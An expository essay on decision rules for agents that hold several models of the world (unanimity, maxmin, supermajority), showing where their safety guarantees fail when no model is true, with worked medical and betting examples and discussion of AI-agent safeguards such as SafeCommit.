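# What an agent that relies on a set of models can guarantee when none of the models is true

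## Agents that use a set of models, and what it means for all the models to be wrong

In decision theory, a model is a description of the world that assigns a probability to each possible outcome of each action. The textbook agent has one model and takes the action with the highest expected value under it. Economists, statisticians and control engineers have also studied agents that keep several models at once, called a model set. Some of these agents act only when the models agree, and others pick the action whose worst result across the models is least bad. An agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program.

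Such an agent is appealing because it is cautious. Its designer can often promise something about it, for instance that it will not drop an existing practice for a worse one, but the promise usually holds only if one of the models is right. The true environment is the process that actually produces the outcomes of the agent's actions. Machine learning researchers use "realizability" for the case where the model set contains the true environment and "misspecification" for the case where it does not. A conditional guarantee requires the true environment to be in the set, while an unconditional guarantee does not.

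### Why keep several models

The usual starting point is the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases, either from calculation or from past statistics, as an insurer with long fire records does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, such as judging whether a new kind of business will be profitable. Knight did not propose keeping a set of models. He thought the difference between risk and uncertainty has no effect on conduct in an isolated decision, because people turn their opinion into a rough probability and act on that.

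A puzzle about bets did much to motivate the later move from a single model to a set. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with the version that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in an unknown mix. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences. If that probability is p, preferring to bet on black from urn A implies that p is below one half, and preferring to bet on red from urn A implies that 1 − p is also below one half.

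An agent that averages over all the possible mixes in urn B, treating the colours alike, gets a probability of one half, the same as for urn A. This does not resolve the puzzle, because the agent then treats an urn it knows to be balanced the same as an urn it knows nothing about. Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the puzzle by supposing that the bettor has too little information to settle on one probability, so keeps a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff. If the set runs from all red to all black, a bet on urn B is worth $0 and a bet on urn A is worth $50.

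Ellsberg's bets show how people choose, which is weak evidence about how they should choose. The better argument for keeping the set of models is that their average prediction can look acceptable even when one of them predicts disaster.

### Three rules for acting on a set

M is the model set, s is the status quo (the action the agent keeps by default), and V_m(a) is the expected value of action a under model m.

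Bewley (2011) describes a decision maker who holds a set of probability distributions and leaves the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under every one of them. This is the unanimity rule:

leave s for a only if V_m(a) > V_m(s) for every m in M.

Economists call the underlying preferences incomplete because, for many pairs of actions, one is better under some models and the other is better under the rest, so the agent ranks neither above the other. In those cases the agent keeps the status quo. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment as the status quo and a new treatment as the alternative. Bewley also found a link with ordinary statistics. In a linear regression with Gaussian noise, a suitable set of starting beliefs leads to a set of estimates with the same properties as a standard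 confidence region. So a unanimity agent behaves rather like a regulator who approves a drug only when the whole confidence interval for its benefit lies above zero.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's bettor follows the maxmin rule:

choose the a with the highest value of min V_m(a), taking the minimum over m in M.

The maxmin rule needs no status quo and, except in ties, gives an answer whatever the models disagree about. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from conditions on an agent's preferences. One of these, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if it rains and one that pays 1 if it stays dry. Half of each bet pays 1/2 whether or not it rains. Under standard expected utility, the agent must find this mixture exactly as good as either bet, but Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the agent to prefer it.

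The supermajority rule lets some of the models dissent. Give each model a weight w_m, with the weights adding up to 1, and fix a threshold q above one half:

leave s for a only if the weights w_m of the models with V_m(a) > V_m(s) add up to at least q.

With equal weights this is a headcount. With q = 1, and some weight on every model, it turns back into unanimity.

The rules can all disagree about the same numbers. Suppose a hospital has four models of how many patients in 100 will recover:

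| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treatment (status quo) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| New drug | 80 | 75 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| New drug and surgery | 90 | 85 | 80 | 10 | 66.25 | 10 |

An agent that averages picks the drug with surgery, but the average of 66.25 doesn't show that, under one model, 90 patients in 100 would not recover. The maxmin rule picks the new drug. The unanimity rule keeps the existing treatment, because model 3 counts against the drug and model 4 against the surgery. A supermajority rule with equal weights and a threshold of three quarters permits either change, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

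Under model 3 the new drug is worse than the existing treatment, but the maxmin agent still adopts it. The agent compares the lowest figure for each treatment, and those two figures can come from different models. Maxmin and unanimity agree when the existing treatment has the same value under every model. If that value were 55, a new treatment would be better under all the models exactly when its lowest figure was above 55.

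Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues combined the two rules in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010). In their account, unanimity covers the choices an agent can convince other people are right, and maxmin covers the choices it makes when it has to decide anyway. They proved that, under some standard background conditions, the same set of models underlies both kinds of choice exactly when two further conditions hold. First, the agent's final choices must follow the unanimity rule whenever that rule ranks the actions. Second, the agent must prefer an action with a fixed value to an uncertain one unless the models unanimously support the uncertain one. They acknowledge that the second condition is much more demanding than the first, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an action by its worst case. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective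 Rationality* (2020) describes the contrast in policy terms, with unanimity as a requirement that all the experts agree and maxmin as the precautionary principle.

None of this theory requires the models in the set to be accurate. Gilboa and colleagues note in a footnote that their "objective" rationality does not refer to truth and that "intersubjective" would be more exact. An agent can satisfy all their conditions even if every model in its set is badly wrong. The theorems concern only the coherence of the agent's preferences, so they don't provide a safety guarantee, which would have to cover what happens to the patients.

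### Chance, doubt between models, and doubt about all of them

*Three layers of uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains within a single model. Model ambiguity is doubt about which model in the set is right. Model misspecification is doubt about whether any of them is right. Someone who asks several experts for the probability of a disease faces all three, because each expert gives only a probability, the experts disagree, and all of them may be wrong.

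They tested the distinction with decks of black and red cards. In the deck for plain risk, half the cards were black. In the ambiguity deck, the share of black cards was one of two stated figures, such as 25% or 75%, but participants weren't told how likely each was. In the misspecification deck, there was at least a 50% chance that the share was one of those two figures, but it could also be something else that the experimenters left unstated. The 125 students in the main experiment would give up an average of 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity, and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and online participants supported the distinction.

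Ellsberg's urn could not have shown this, because an urn of 100 balls has 101 possible mixes and anyone can list them all. Even with the new decks, participants knew that their list was more likely right than not. Outside a laboratory, an agent seldom knows how likely its list is to be right.

Being more careful about the weights on the models does not help with the third kind of doubt. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, treat doubt about the weights and doubt about each model's own probabilities as separate problems. Suppose the set holds two models of a coin, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with 70%, and the true chance is 50%. For a single toss, weights of two thirds on the first model and one third on the second give exactly 50%. For 100 tosses, no weights give the right prediction, because any mixture of the two models predicts either about 40 heads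 or about 70, while the real coin will land heads about 50 times.

### Lists that contain the truth and lists that do not

Much of the literature leaves out the third kind of doubt. For example, *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) studies a manager who must decide when to replace bus engines without knowing how far the buses will run. The manager keeps every mileage distribution that past data cannot reject at a chosen level of confidence and plans for the worst of them. Blesch and Eisenhauer assume that one of these distributions is true, though the manager doesn't know which. Planning for the worst one protects the manager against a short or unlucky record. But if the company opens a new route next year, the true distribution may lie outside the set, however long the record was. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio,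 Hansen and colleagues, 2025) traces this assumption back to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work and offers a decision rule that drops it.

Statisticians describe how a list of models relates to the truth with three terms from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's 1994 textbook. In the M-closed view, one of the listed models is true, but the statistician does not know which. In the M-completed view, the statistician has a richer belief about the world and uses the listed models as stand-ins for it. In the M-open view, the statistician has no such belief to write down and can only compare the models with data. Vehtari and Ojanen, in a survey of Bayesian methods for comparing models, say that the M-closed view is literally appropriate only when someone knows for certain that the true model is on the list, as when a computer simulation generated the data from one of the listed models.

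Different authors use these labels differently. Clarke and Yao (2023), in *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, use "M-complete" when a best predictor exists but can't be obtained, and "M-open" when no stable process generates the data. Their example of the latter is Shakespeare's complete works as a string of letters, from which no analysis will produce a 155th sonnet. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) uses "M-open" more loosely, for any list that lacks the true model. The difference matters here because the definition of misspecification above assumes a true distribution, and without one the distance between a model and the truth has no meaning.

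The weights in a supermajority rule are also hard to interpret when every model on the list is false. If a model's weight is the probability that it is true, and everyone agrees that none is, then every weight should be zero. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* calls this the main objection to averaging over such a list. Clarke and Yao instead read the weight as a judgement of how well the model would predict. That seems reasonable, but a 90% supermajority then no longer means a 90% chance of being right. Vehtari and Ojanen add that averaging has predicted well in practice, so it is often not too unreasonable to proceed as if the closed view held. But this defence concerns typical predictions, and a cautious agent also has to worry about the rare choice on which all its models fail together.

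### Two ways for a set to miss the truth

The first is an omitted variable. Clarke and Yao mention biologists who believe that an exact account of genes and proteins exists but leave out many of the interactions, hoping they hardly matter. Suppose the new drug cures 80 in 100 patients with healthy kidneys and 30 in 100 with kidney disease. One patient in ten in the trial had kidney disease, so the drug cured 75 in 100 overall. All the hospital's models come from that trial, none has a term for kidney disease, and their predictions range from 70 to 80 in 100. At a hospital where six patients in ten have kidney disease, the drug cures only 50 in 100. Every model's prediction is at least 20 too high, and because they all err in the same direction, their close agreement doesn't reveal the error.

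The second problem is an outcome nobody listed. Suppose every model divides its probability between "recovers" and "does not recover", but 2 patients in 100 recover and then lose their sight a year later. None of the models includes this outcome, so V_m(a) counts those patients as successes. Knight also mentioned such cases, describing occurrences so "unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. A hospital that keeps good records could find the kidney problem in its own files, but files from before the first case of blindness would not help it with this problem.

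### How far a model is from the truth

Nobody expects a model to be exactly right, so an agent's designer needs a way to tell small errors from large ones. Two measures of error are common in this literature.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. If a coin truly lands heads 60% of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 50%, the distance for one toss is 0.1. The distance grows with the length of the record. For 100 tosses, the probabilities differ most for the event "at least 56 heads", which has a probability of about 82% under the truth and 14% under the model, and the distance is about 0.69.

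KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, measures how fast evidence builds up against a model. After each toss, take the logarithm of the probability that the truth gave to the result and subtract the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. The average difference is the KL divergence. For the same coin it is

0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02

per toss, in natural logarithms. After 100 tosses the total is about 2, so the sequence is typically some seven times as probable under the truth as under the model.

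The two measures treat unlisted outcomes differently. Suppose a coin lands on its edge once in 100 tosses, and otherwise heads and tails are equally likely. For one toss, a model with 50% heads, 50% tails and no edge has a total variation distance of only 0.01 from the truth, but its KL divergence is infinite because it gives the edge zero probability. Neither measure accounts for the stakes. If the unlisted outcome were blindness from a drug, both values would be the same, but the 1% chance might be a reason not to use the drug.

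The distance from the truth to a set of models is the distance to the nearest model in the set. If a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and the chance of heads is 40% in one model and 70% in the other, that distance is 0.1 in total variation for one toss. When an agent chooses between actions, each action has its own distance. A model can match the truth perfectly for an existing treatment that a hospital has years of records on, and be badly wrong about a drug that no patient there has taken.

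## Write down the guarantee and find where it needs the truth to be in the set

Each of the three rules comes with a promise that takes a line or two to prove, and each proof has a step that fails when the true environment is missing from the model set. Let t be the true environment, so that V_t(a) is what action a is really worth on average. Let G_m(a) be the gain from leaving the status quo under model m:

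G_m(a) = V_m(a) − V_m(s).

### Unanimity: no expected loss against the status quo

The unanimity rule permits an action a only if G_m(a) > 0 for every model m in M. If the true model t is in M, then G_t(a) > 0, so leaving the status quo for a raises the true expected value. The proof needs t to be in M because otherwise the agent has not checked that G_t(a) is positive.

The guarantee is about averages. An action with a true average gain of 5 can still turn out badly on a particular occasion, and the rule doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be.

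Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, prove the same thing for problems with many steps, such as deciding when a battery should buy and sell energy. They start with the policy already in use and an estimated model of the environment, with a margin of error for every situation and action. Then they look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the current one across all the models within those margins. This gain can't be negative, because keeping the current policy gives a gain of zero. Their first assumption is that the true probabilities lie within the margins. They can calculate margins that contain the true probabilities with any chosen confidence, provided their data come from the true process.

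The agent has to compare the two policies under the same model. In one of the paper's examples, an uncertain event adds or subtracts 10 whichever policy is in use, and the new policy earns 1 more for certain. The new policy is therefore worth 11 or −9, and the old one 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case (−9) with the old one's best case (+10) rejects the change, but the unanimity rule permits it because it gains 1 under every model.

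They also show that an agent may do better by flipping a coin. Suppose one action gains 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, and another does the reverse. Neither action is better than the status quo under both models, but a fair coin flip between them has an expected gain of 1/2 under both.

More recent work on medical and economic policy has the same structure. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), the best rule by this standard keeps the existing decision for a person whenever the range of effects consistent with the data and assumptions includes zero. If the true effect lies outside that range, the rule may drop a good treatment or adopt a harmful one.

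### Maxmin: a floor, which may be below the status quo

Let a* be the action that the maxmin rule picks, and let F be its lowest value across the models in M. If t is in M, then V_t(a*) ≥ F, because V_t(a*) is one of the values over which F is the minimum. F is an absolute floor, so the agent can state it before acting. A hospital that finds its floor too low can keep its existing treatment or collect more data.

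The agent can stay above the floor and still do worse than the status quo. In the hospital table above, the maxmin rule picks the new drug. If model 3 is the true environment, the floor of 50 recoveries in 100 holds, but five fewer patients in 100 recover than would with the existing treatment.

This problem disappears when the agent knows exactly what the status quo is worth, because maxmin then agrees with unanimity. Petrik and colleagues prove that this also holds for problems with many steps. They argue that the assumption is often a reasonable approximation, because an organisation's data usually come from running its current policy. However, good data on the status quo do not improve the models of the alternative.

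### Supermajority: an error rate, if the weights are right

A supermajority rule can't guarantee anything about a particular environment, even when the true environment is in the set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the correct member may be outvoted. Using the highest probability of harm that any member gives avoids this, because that probability can't be lower than the correct member's.

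The supermajority rule gives an error rate if the weights are calibrated, meaning that a model with weight 0.2 is the true environment in 20% of cases. The rule departs from the status quo only if the dissenting models have a total weight of at most 1 − q, so the probability that the true model is among them is also at most 1 − q. With a threshold of 90%, at most one permitted change in ten fails to improve on the status quo.

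The true environment has to be in the set here too, because if the weights are calibrated and add up to 1, there is no chance that it is missing.

An error rate also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Suppose models with a total weight of 0.9 give an action a gain of 1 and the rest give it a loss of 1,000. A 90% rule permits the action, though its average gain is −99.1. An agent that averaged over the models would refuse. A designer who picks a supermajority rule because unanimity is too strict needs a separate limit on losses.

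### When the agent selects its models by weight

Some agents build their set by keeping the models they currently find most probable. The guarantee then depends on how much probability the agent gave the true model at the start.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study a maxmin agent of this kind. It keeps the most probable models and leaves out a remainder with a total weight of at most r. It can also hand a choice to a mentor, a person or trusted policy. For a large class of events, they bound the probability that the agent itself ever causes an event that has never happened before. The bound is

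r / (c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true environment and c is a positive number that depends on the event. With r = 0.0001, c = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the bound is 10%. If w is only 0.0001, the bound comes to 10, which says nothing about a probability. At w = 0 there is no bound at all.

Cohen and Hutter suggest including every environment that a computer program can simulate, in a technical sense that allows for chance. They argue that with so large a class, it is harmless to assume that the truth is in the set. But no real computer could run such an agent, and spreading the starting weight over so many models leaves very little for the true one. They reply that a long period in which the mentor makes the choices could raise the true model's weight before the agent takes over. This learning works as they describe only if the true model had some weight to begin with.

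Bengio and colleagues' guarantee has a similar condition. Their method ranks theories by current probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the truth's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

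Their experiment was a simulation in which the truth was certain to be one of the 1,024 hidden settings the agent considered. The agent had ten actions and started with equal weight on every setting. A 95% guarantee therefore required α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost all actions. With larger values, it allowed more actions, and it usually underestimated the harm from the dangerous ones.

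### Three models that are all too optimistic

This example shows what happens when the truth is not in the set of models. The status quo is worth 0. Action A gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 80 if it fails, so its expected gain is 20 − 100p, where p is the chance of failure. Action B gains 6 or loses 4, so its expected gain is 6 − 10p. Each cell gives the expected gain, with the chance of failure in brackets.

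| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Fourth model, added later | True environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (+20 or −80) | 4 (0.16) | 6 (0.14) | 9 (0.11) | −5 (0.25) | −10 (0.30) |
| B (+6 or −4) | 1 (0.50) | 2 (0.40) | 2 (0.40) | 2 (0.40) | 1.5 (0.45) |

With only the first three models, the unanimity rule permits both actions. If the agent then takes the permitted action with the higher average, it takes A. The maxmin rule also picks A, because its lowest value is 4, against 1 for B and 0 for the status quo. Both agents lose 10 on average, although the unanimity rule guaranteed no expected loss and the maxmin rule guaranteed an expected value of at least 4. Both guarantees were correctly derived from the assumption that the true model is in the set, which is false here.

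A breaks even at a failure chance of 0.20, so an error of just over 0.04 in the most pessimistic model would turn the gain into a loss. B breaks even at 0.60, which is 0.10 above its worst model. A therefore tolerates less error than B, even though it has the higher floor. Neither rule accounts for this, but adding a margin of error to each model would.

The fourth model is also false, since it gives A a failure chance of 0.25 when the truth is 0.30. Once it is added, the unanimity rule permits only B and the maxmin rule also switches to B, so agents using either rule gain 1.5 on average. A three-quarters rule with equal weights still permits A, because three of the four models favour it. If an agent using that rule chooses between permitted actions by their average payoff across the models, it takes A (3.5 against 1.75) and loses 10.

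The three-quarters agent would do better than the unanimity agent if the fourth model were the bad one. If A's true failure chance were 0.11, the three-quarters agent would gain 9, and the unanimity agent would miss that gain because of one mistaken model. The example shows that one pessimistic model can prevent a loss without being true, but it doesn't show that unanimity is the better rule.

### The set needs only one model that is pessimistic enough

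The proofs above used less than they assumed. For unanimity, suppose the agent chooses a, and some model m in the set satisfies

G_m(a) ≤ G_t(a).

The rule permitted a, so G_m(a) > 0, and therefore G_t(a) > 0. The guarantee holds if at least one member of the set is at least as pessimistic as the truth about the chosen action's advantage over the status quo, even if that member is wrong about everything else and the true environment is not in the set.

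For maxmin the condition is V_m(a*) ≤ V_t(a*) for some m in the set. Then V_t(a*) ≥ V_m(a*) ≥ F, and the floor holds.

Action B meets both conditions. No model gives its true failure chance of 0.45, but model 1 gives a higher one, 0.50. Action A meets neither, even with the fourth model, since −5 is more optimistic than −10. That does no harm here, because the agent rejects A once it has the fourth model. The unanimity agent avoids a loss as long as, for each action that truly loses, at least one model predicts no gain. To rely on the size of the predicted gain as well, it needs a model that is at least as pessimistic as the truth.

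The unanimity condition has to be about the action's advantage over the status quo. Suppose the action is truly worth 50 and the status quo 55, while the set's only model puts them at 40 and 30. The model underestimates the action by 10 and the status quo by 25, so it shows a gain of 10 when the action actually loses 5.

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, prove a version of the maxmin condition for problems with many steps. At each step, the agent has a value for every situation that could come next. Its estimate for the whole plan is safe if, at every step, some model in the set predicts an average next value no higher than the true average. In one of their experiments, the five possible next situations have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose all five are truly equally likely, so the average is 3. A set whose only model gives the third situation probability 1 also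 predicts an average of 3, so the condition holds, even though the total variation distance between that model and the truth is 0.8. A model can therefore be far from the truth and still give a safe estimate, as long as the values stay the same. If the first situation's value changed to −100, the model would still predict 3, but the true average would be about −17.

The weaker condition is hard to use because the agent picks the action its models favour most. Suppose it considers twenty actions that all truly lose, and each has an independent 5% chance of showing a gain in every model built from the data. The chance that at least one shows a gain in every model is 64%, and the agent will then choose from those that do. If instead the set has a 95% chance of containing the true environment, the chance of any such mistake is at most 5%, however many actions there are, because the true environment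 shows a loss for every losing action.

Petrik and Russell avoid this problem by conditioning their probabilities on the data. Given the data, the agent's choice is fixed, so a 95% probability that holds for each action also holds for the chosen one. In their single-step test with 200 simulated datasets and a 95% target, their smaller sets gave a false floor about 5% of the time, as intended. The usual sets, built to contain the truth, never gave a false floor, so they were larger than necessary. But the 95% comes from a prior distribution over possible environments, so the guarantee now assumes that the prior is right instead of that the set contains the truth. The test met this assumption because it drew the truth from the same prior.

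### Mixtures of the models

For a one-off choice, the promises also hold if the truth is a mixture of the models in the set. Suppose model m is chosen with probability λ_m and then generates the outcome. The true gain is the average of G_m(a) with weights λ_m, so it is positive if every G_m(a) is positive. Likewise, if the value under every model is at least F, the true value is at least F. With the first three models, the promise about A therefore covers every failure chance from 0.11 to 0.16, but not 0.30.

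The supermajority rule does not provide this protection. If three models predict a gain of 1 from an action and the fourth predicts a loss of 10, a three-quarters rule permits the action, even though its expected loss under an equal mixture of the four is 1.75.

As with the coin in the previous section, a mixture that fits one toss may not fit several. Suppose one model gives a coin a 20% chance of heads and another gives it 80%, while the true coin is fair. A bet on two tosses pays 10 if they match and loses 15 if they differ. Under either model the tosses match 68% of the time, so the bet gains 2 on average and the unanimity rule permits it. With the fair coin they match half the time, and the bet loses 2.5 on average. The mixture argument would apply if one of the two biased coins were picked at the start and used for both tosses. For the argument to cover a plan with several steps, the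 truth has to be a mixture of the models' predictions for the whole sequence.

### Add the probability that the truth is missing

To turn a conditional promise into an overall one, the designer has to add the case where its assumption is false:

P(harm) = P(harm if the truth is in the set) × P(the truth is in the set) + P(harm if it is missing) × P(it is missing).

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to scientific arguments about catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if the argument is flawed, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument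 is flawed. They require only that the theory and model be adequate for the purpose, which fits the condition above that a false model is good enough if it is pessimistic enough about the action.

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that act on stored notes. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder because its notes say the folder holds temporary files. The note may still be right, or someone may have since put shared results in the folder. The system lists possible worlds like these, removes those that fit the evidence too badly, and permits an action only if it is safe in every world that remains. If no action passes, the agent makes a low-risk check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or it waits, asks for approval or declines to act.

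Their first proposition is a probabilistic version of the unanimity guarantee. If the remaining worlds include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, the probability of an unsafe action is at most α. The proof is that an action that is safe in every remaining world can be unsafe in the true world only if the true world is not among them.

The value of α comes from calibration. The designers take past cases in which they know the true world, and give it a score for how badly it fits the evidence. With 2,000 cases and α at 5%, they use the 1,901st smallest score as the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the true world will fall within the cut-off at least 95% of the time. But this can only work if the system thought of the true world in the first place. Akewar and Ranjan therefore add β, the probability that it never proposed the true world at all:

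P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β.

In effect they take harm to be certain when the truth is missing, which is cautious and saves them from having to estimate it.

The researchers tested the formula in a simulator in which each case had three to six possible worlds and three possible actions. An agent that relied on the single best-fitting world acted unsafely in 41.2% of cases. SafeCommit did so in 2.6% when the true world was always on the list and α was 5%. The researchers then left the true world off the list at random. When it was missing in 5% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 6.2%, and when it was missing in 10.1%, they rose to 10.1%, against a bound of 15.1%. These figures imply that roughly three in four omissions led to an unsafe action. The agent never fell back on waiting or asking for approval, at any miss rate. When the true world was missing, the remaining worlds could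 agree on a wrong action, and the agent then took it.

The bound has some further limits:

- It is a share of all cases, including those in which the agent does nothing. A version of SafeCommit without the extra checks acted in only 47.2% of cases and acted unsafely in 2.5%, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe.
- It covers one action. Over twenty actions, 5% each could add up to near certainty, so Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget between them.
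- It assumes that the designers know which actions are safe in which world. If they have marked a harmful action as safe, having the true world on the list doesn't help.

The same method gives an overall promise about expected gains. With the first three models, action A gains at least 4 if the truth is in the set. If the truth is missing, the worst possible result is a certain loss of 80. With a miss probability of β, the expected gain is at least

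4(1 − β) − 80β,

which is positive only if β is below about 4.8%. For action B the corresponding expression is (1 − β) − 4β, which is positive for any β below 20%. An agent that wants an overall promise and thinks there is a 10% chance that its models have all missed the truth should choose B, though both of the original rules favour A. Even this promise needs an assumption, namely that A can't cost more than 80.

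### What could justify a number for the miss probability

More calibration does not reduce β, since it only adjusts how the system treats the worlds it has thought of. Akewar and Ranjan say designers need separate audits. A team could take past cases in which the facts later came out, run the system on the evidence available at the time, and count how often it failed to propose what turned out to be true. If the system never omitted the truth in 300 independent cases, the team could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 cases, again with no omissions.

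In SafeCommit, two worlds are interchangeable if the same actions are safe in both, so the audit only has to count an omission when no proposed world is interchangeable with the true one. But the audit still depends on someone discovering the truth afterwards, and on future cases resembling past ones. If the records stopped at six months, it would not have found the drug that causes blindness a year after treatment.

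Another possibility is a method from statistics known as the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a hospital has recorded the causes of 1,000 treatment failures, and 30 of those causes appear exactly once. The estimate is that the next failure has a 3% chance of having a cause the hospital has never seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate, taken from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. For N independent cases from the same source, the error is at most

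1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with a probability of at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, this comes to about 16 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.6 points for 100,000. The hospital's 3% could therefore be as high as 19%, which is far too imprecise to justify choosing action A.

What the estimate measures also depends on where the cases come from. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for new knowledge, uses it for the chance that the same generator will next produce something new. If an agent asks a language model for possible worlds 1,000 times and keeps getting the same twelve, the estimate is zero, even if the truth is a thirteenth that the model would never produce.

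*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for language models that answer questions. A designer may want a list of answers that includes the right one 90% of the time, from a model that finds it within a few attempts in only 60–70% of cases. The paper adds an extra entry, "Everything Else", whenever the right answer may be missing. This restores the 90% guarantee, but a list with that entry gives the user almost no information. A unanimity agent could similarly add an "everything else" model. Because that model would put no limits on what an action might do, the agent would reject every action that could conceivably turn out worse than the status quo.

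When there are no suitable cases to count, designers can look at how often similar arguments have failed. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large medical database was about 6 in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Such figures seem to be fair grounds for rejecting a claim that β is one in a million, but they are much weaker support for a claim that β is small, because a retraction rate for medical papers provides little evidence about a particular set of models.

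The remaining option is to build up the number from expert judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this with part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. They treated the part's seven components as independent and all necessary, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. Action A requires almost the same overall confidence, since its promise fails once the miss probability passes 4.8%. If the case for the model set rested on seven such claims, for example that no important variable is missing and that the patients resemble those in the trial, the designer would have to be 99.3% sure of each one.

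## Check what learning does to a set that lacks the truth

The guarantees so far are for a fixed set of models, but most agents also learn. They give each model a weight, raise the weights of the models that predict well, and drop any model whose weight becomes negligible. If the true environment is in the set, the agent has good reason to become less cautious, because the models it drops are false. But when every model is false, the agent may drop the one that was preventing it from taking harmful actions.

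### Belief settles on the model that fits best

Bayes's rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the latest observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out how the weights behave in the long run when no model is true. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) restates his result for a finite list of models and independent observations from one unchanging source. With probability one, the weight concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, or on several models if they tie.

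*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a short argument for two models. Let D₁ and D₂ be the models' KL divergences from the truth.

1. Each observation multiplies the odds of model 1 against model 2 by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it.
2. The logarithm of the odds after n observations is therefore the logarithm of the starting odds plus a sum of n terms.
3. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms approaches D₂ − D₁.
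4. So the odds after n observations are roughly the starting odds times e^(n(D₂ − D₁)).

If D₁ is smaller, the odds in favour of model 1 grow exponentially, and the starting weights can only delay this. The formula doesn't include payoffs, so whether a model keeps its weight depends on how well it predicts the observations, not on whether an agent that trusts it makes good decisions.

The argument needs at least one model that gives nonzero probability to everything that happens. Otherwise Bayes's rule divides zero by zero, a case that Esponda and Pouzo exclude by assumption. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version for infinite families of models, in which belief concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence.

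### A coin that becomes dangerous after 100 tosses

Suppose an agent watches a coin and may bet before each toss. The bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1.5 on tails, so it breaks even if the chance of heads is 60%. The agent has two models, and both are wrong.

| | Chance of heads | Expected gain from the bet | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low model | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.223 |
| High model | 0.7 | +0.25 | 0.087 |
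| True coin | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

At first the unanimity rule correctly forbids the bet, because the bet loses under the low model. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of the high model by 3.5 and each tail multiplies them by 0.375, so after 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are about 800,000 to 1. The agent then drops the low model, takes the bet because it wins under the high model, and starts losing an average of 0.25 per toss.

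The original set was safe because the truth lay between its members. A mixture with weight 0.4 on the low model and 0.6 on the high one gives heads a 50% chance, so the mixture argument from the previous section covered any bet on a single toss. A set with only one of these models allows no such mixture, so it loses this protection.

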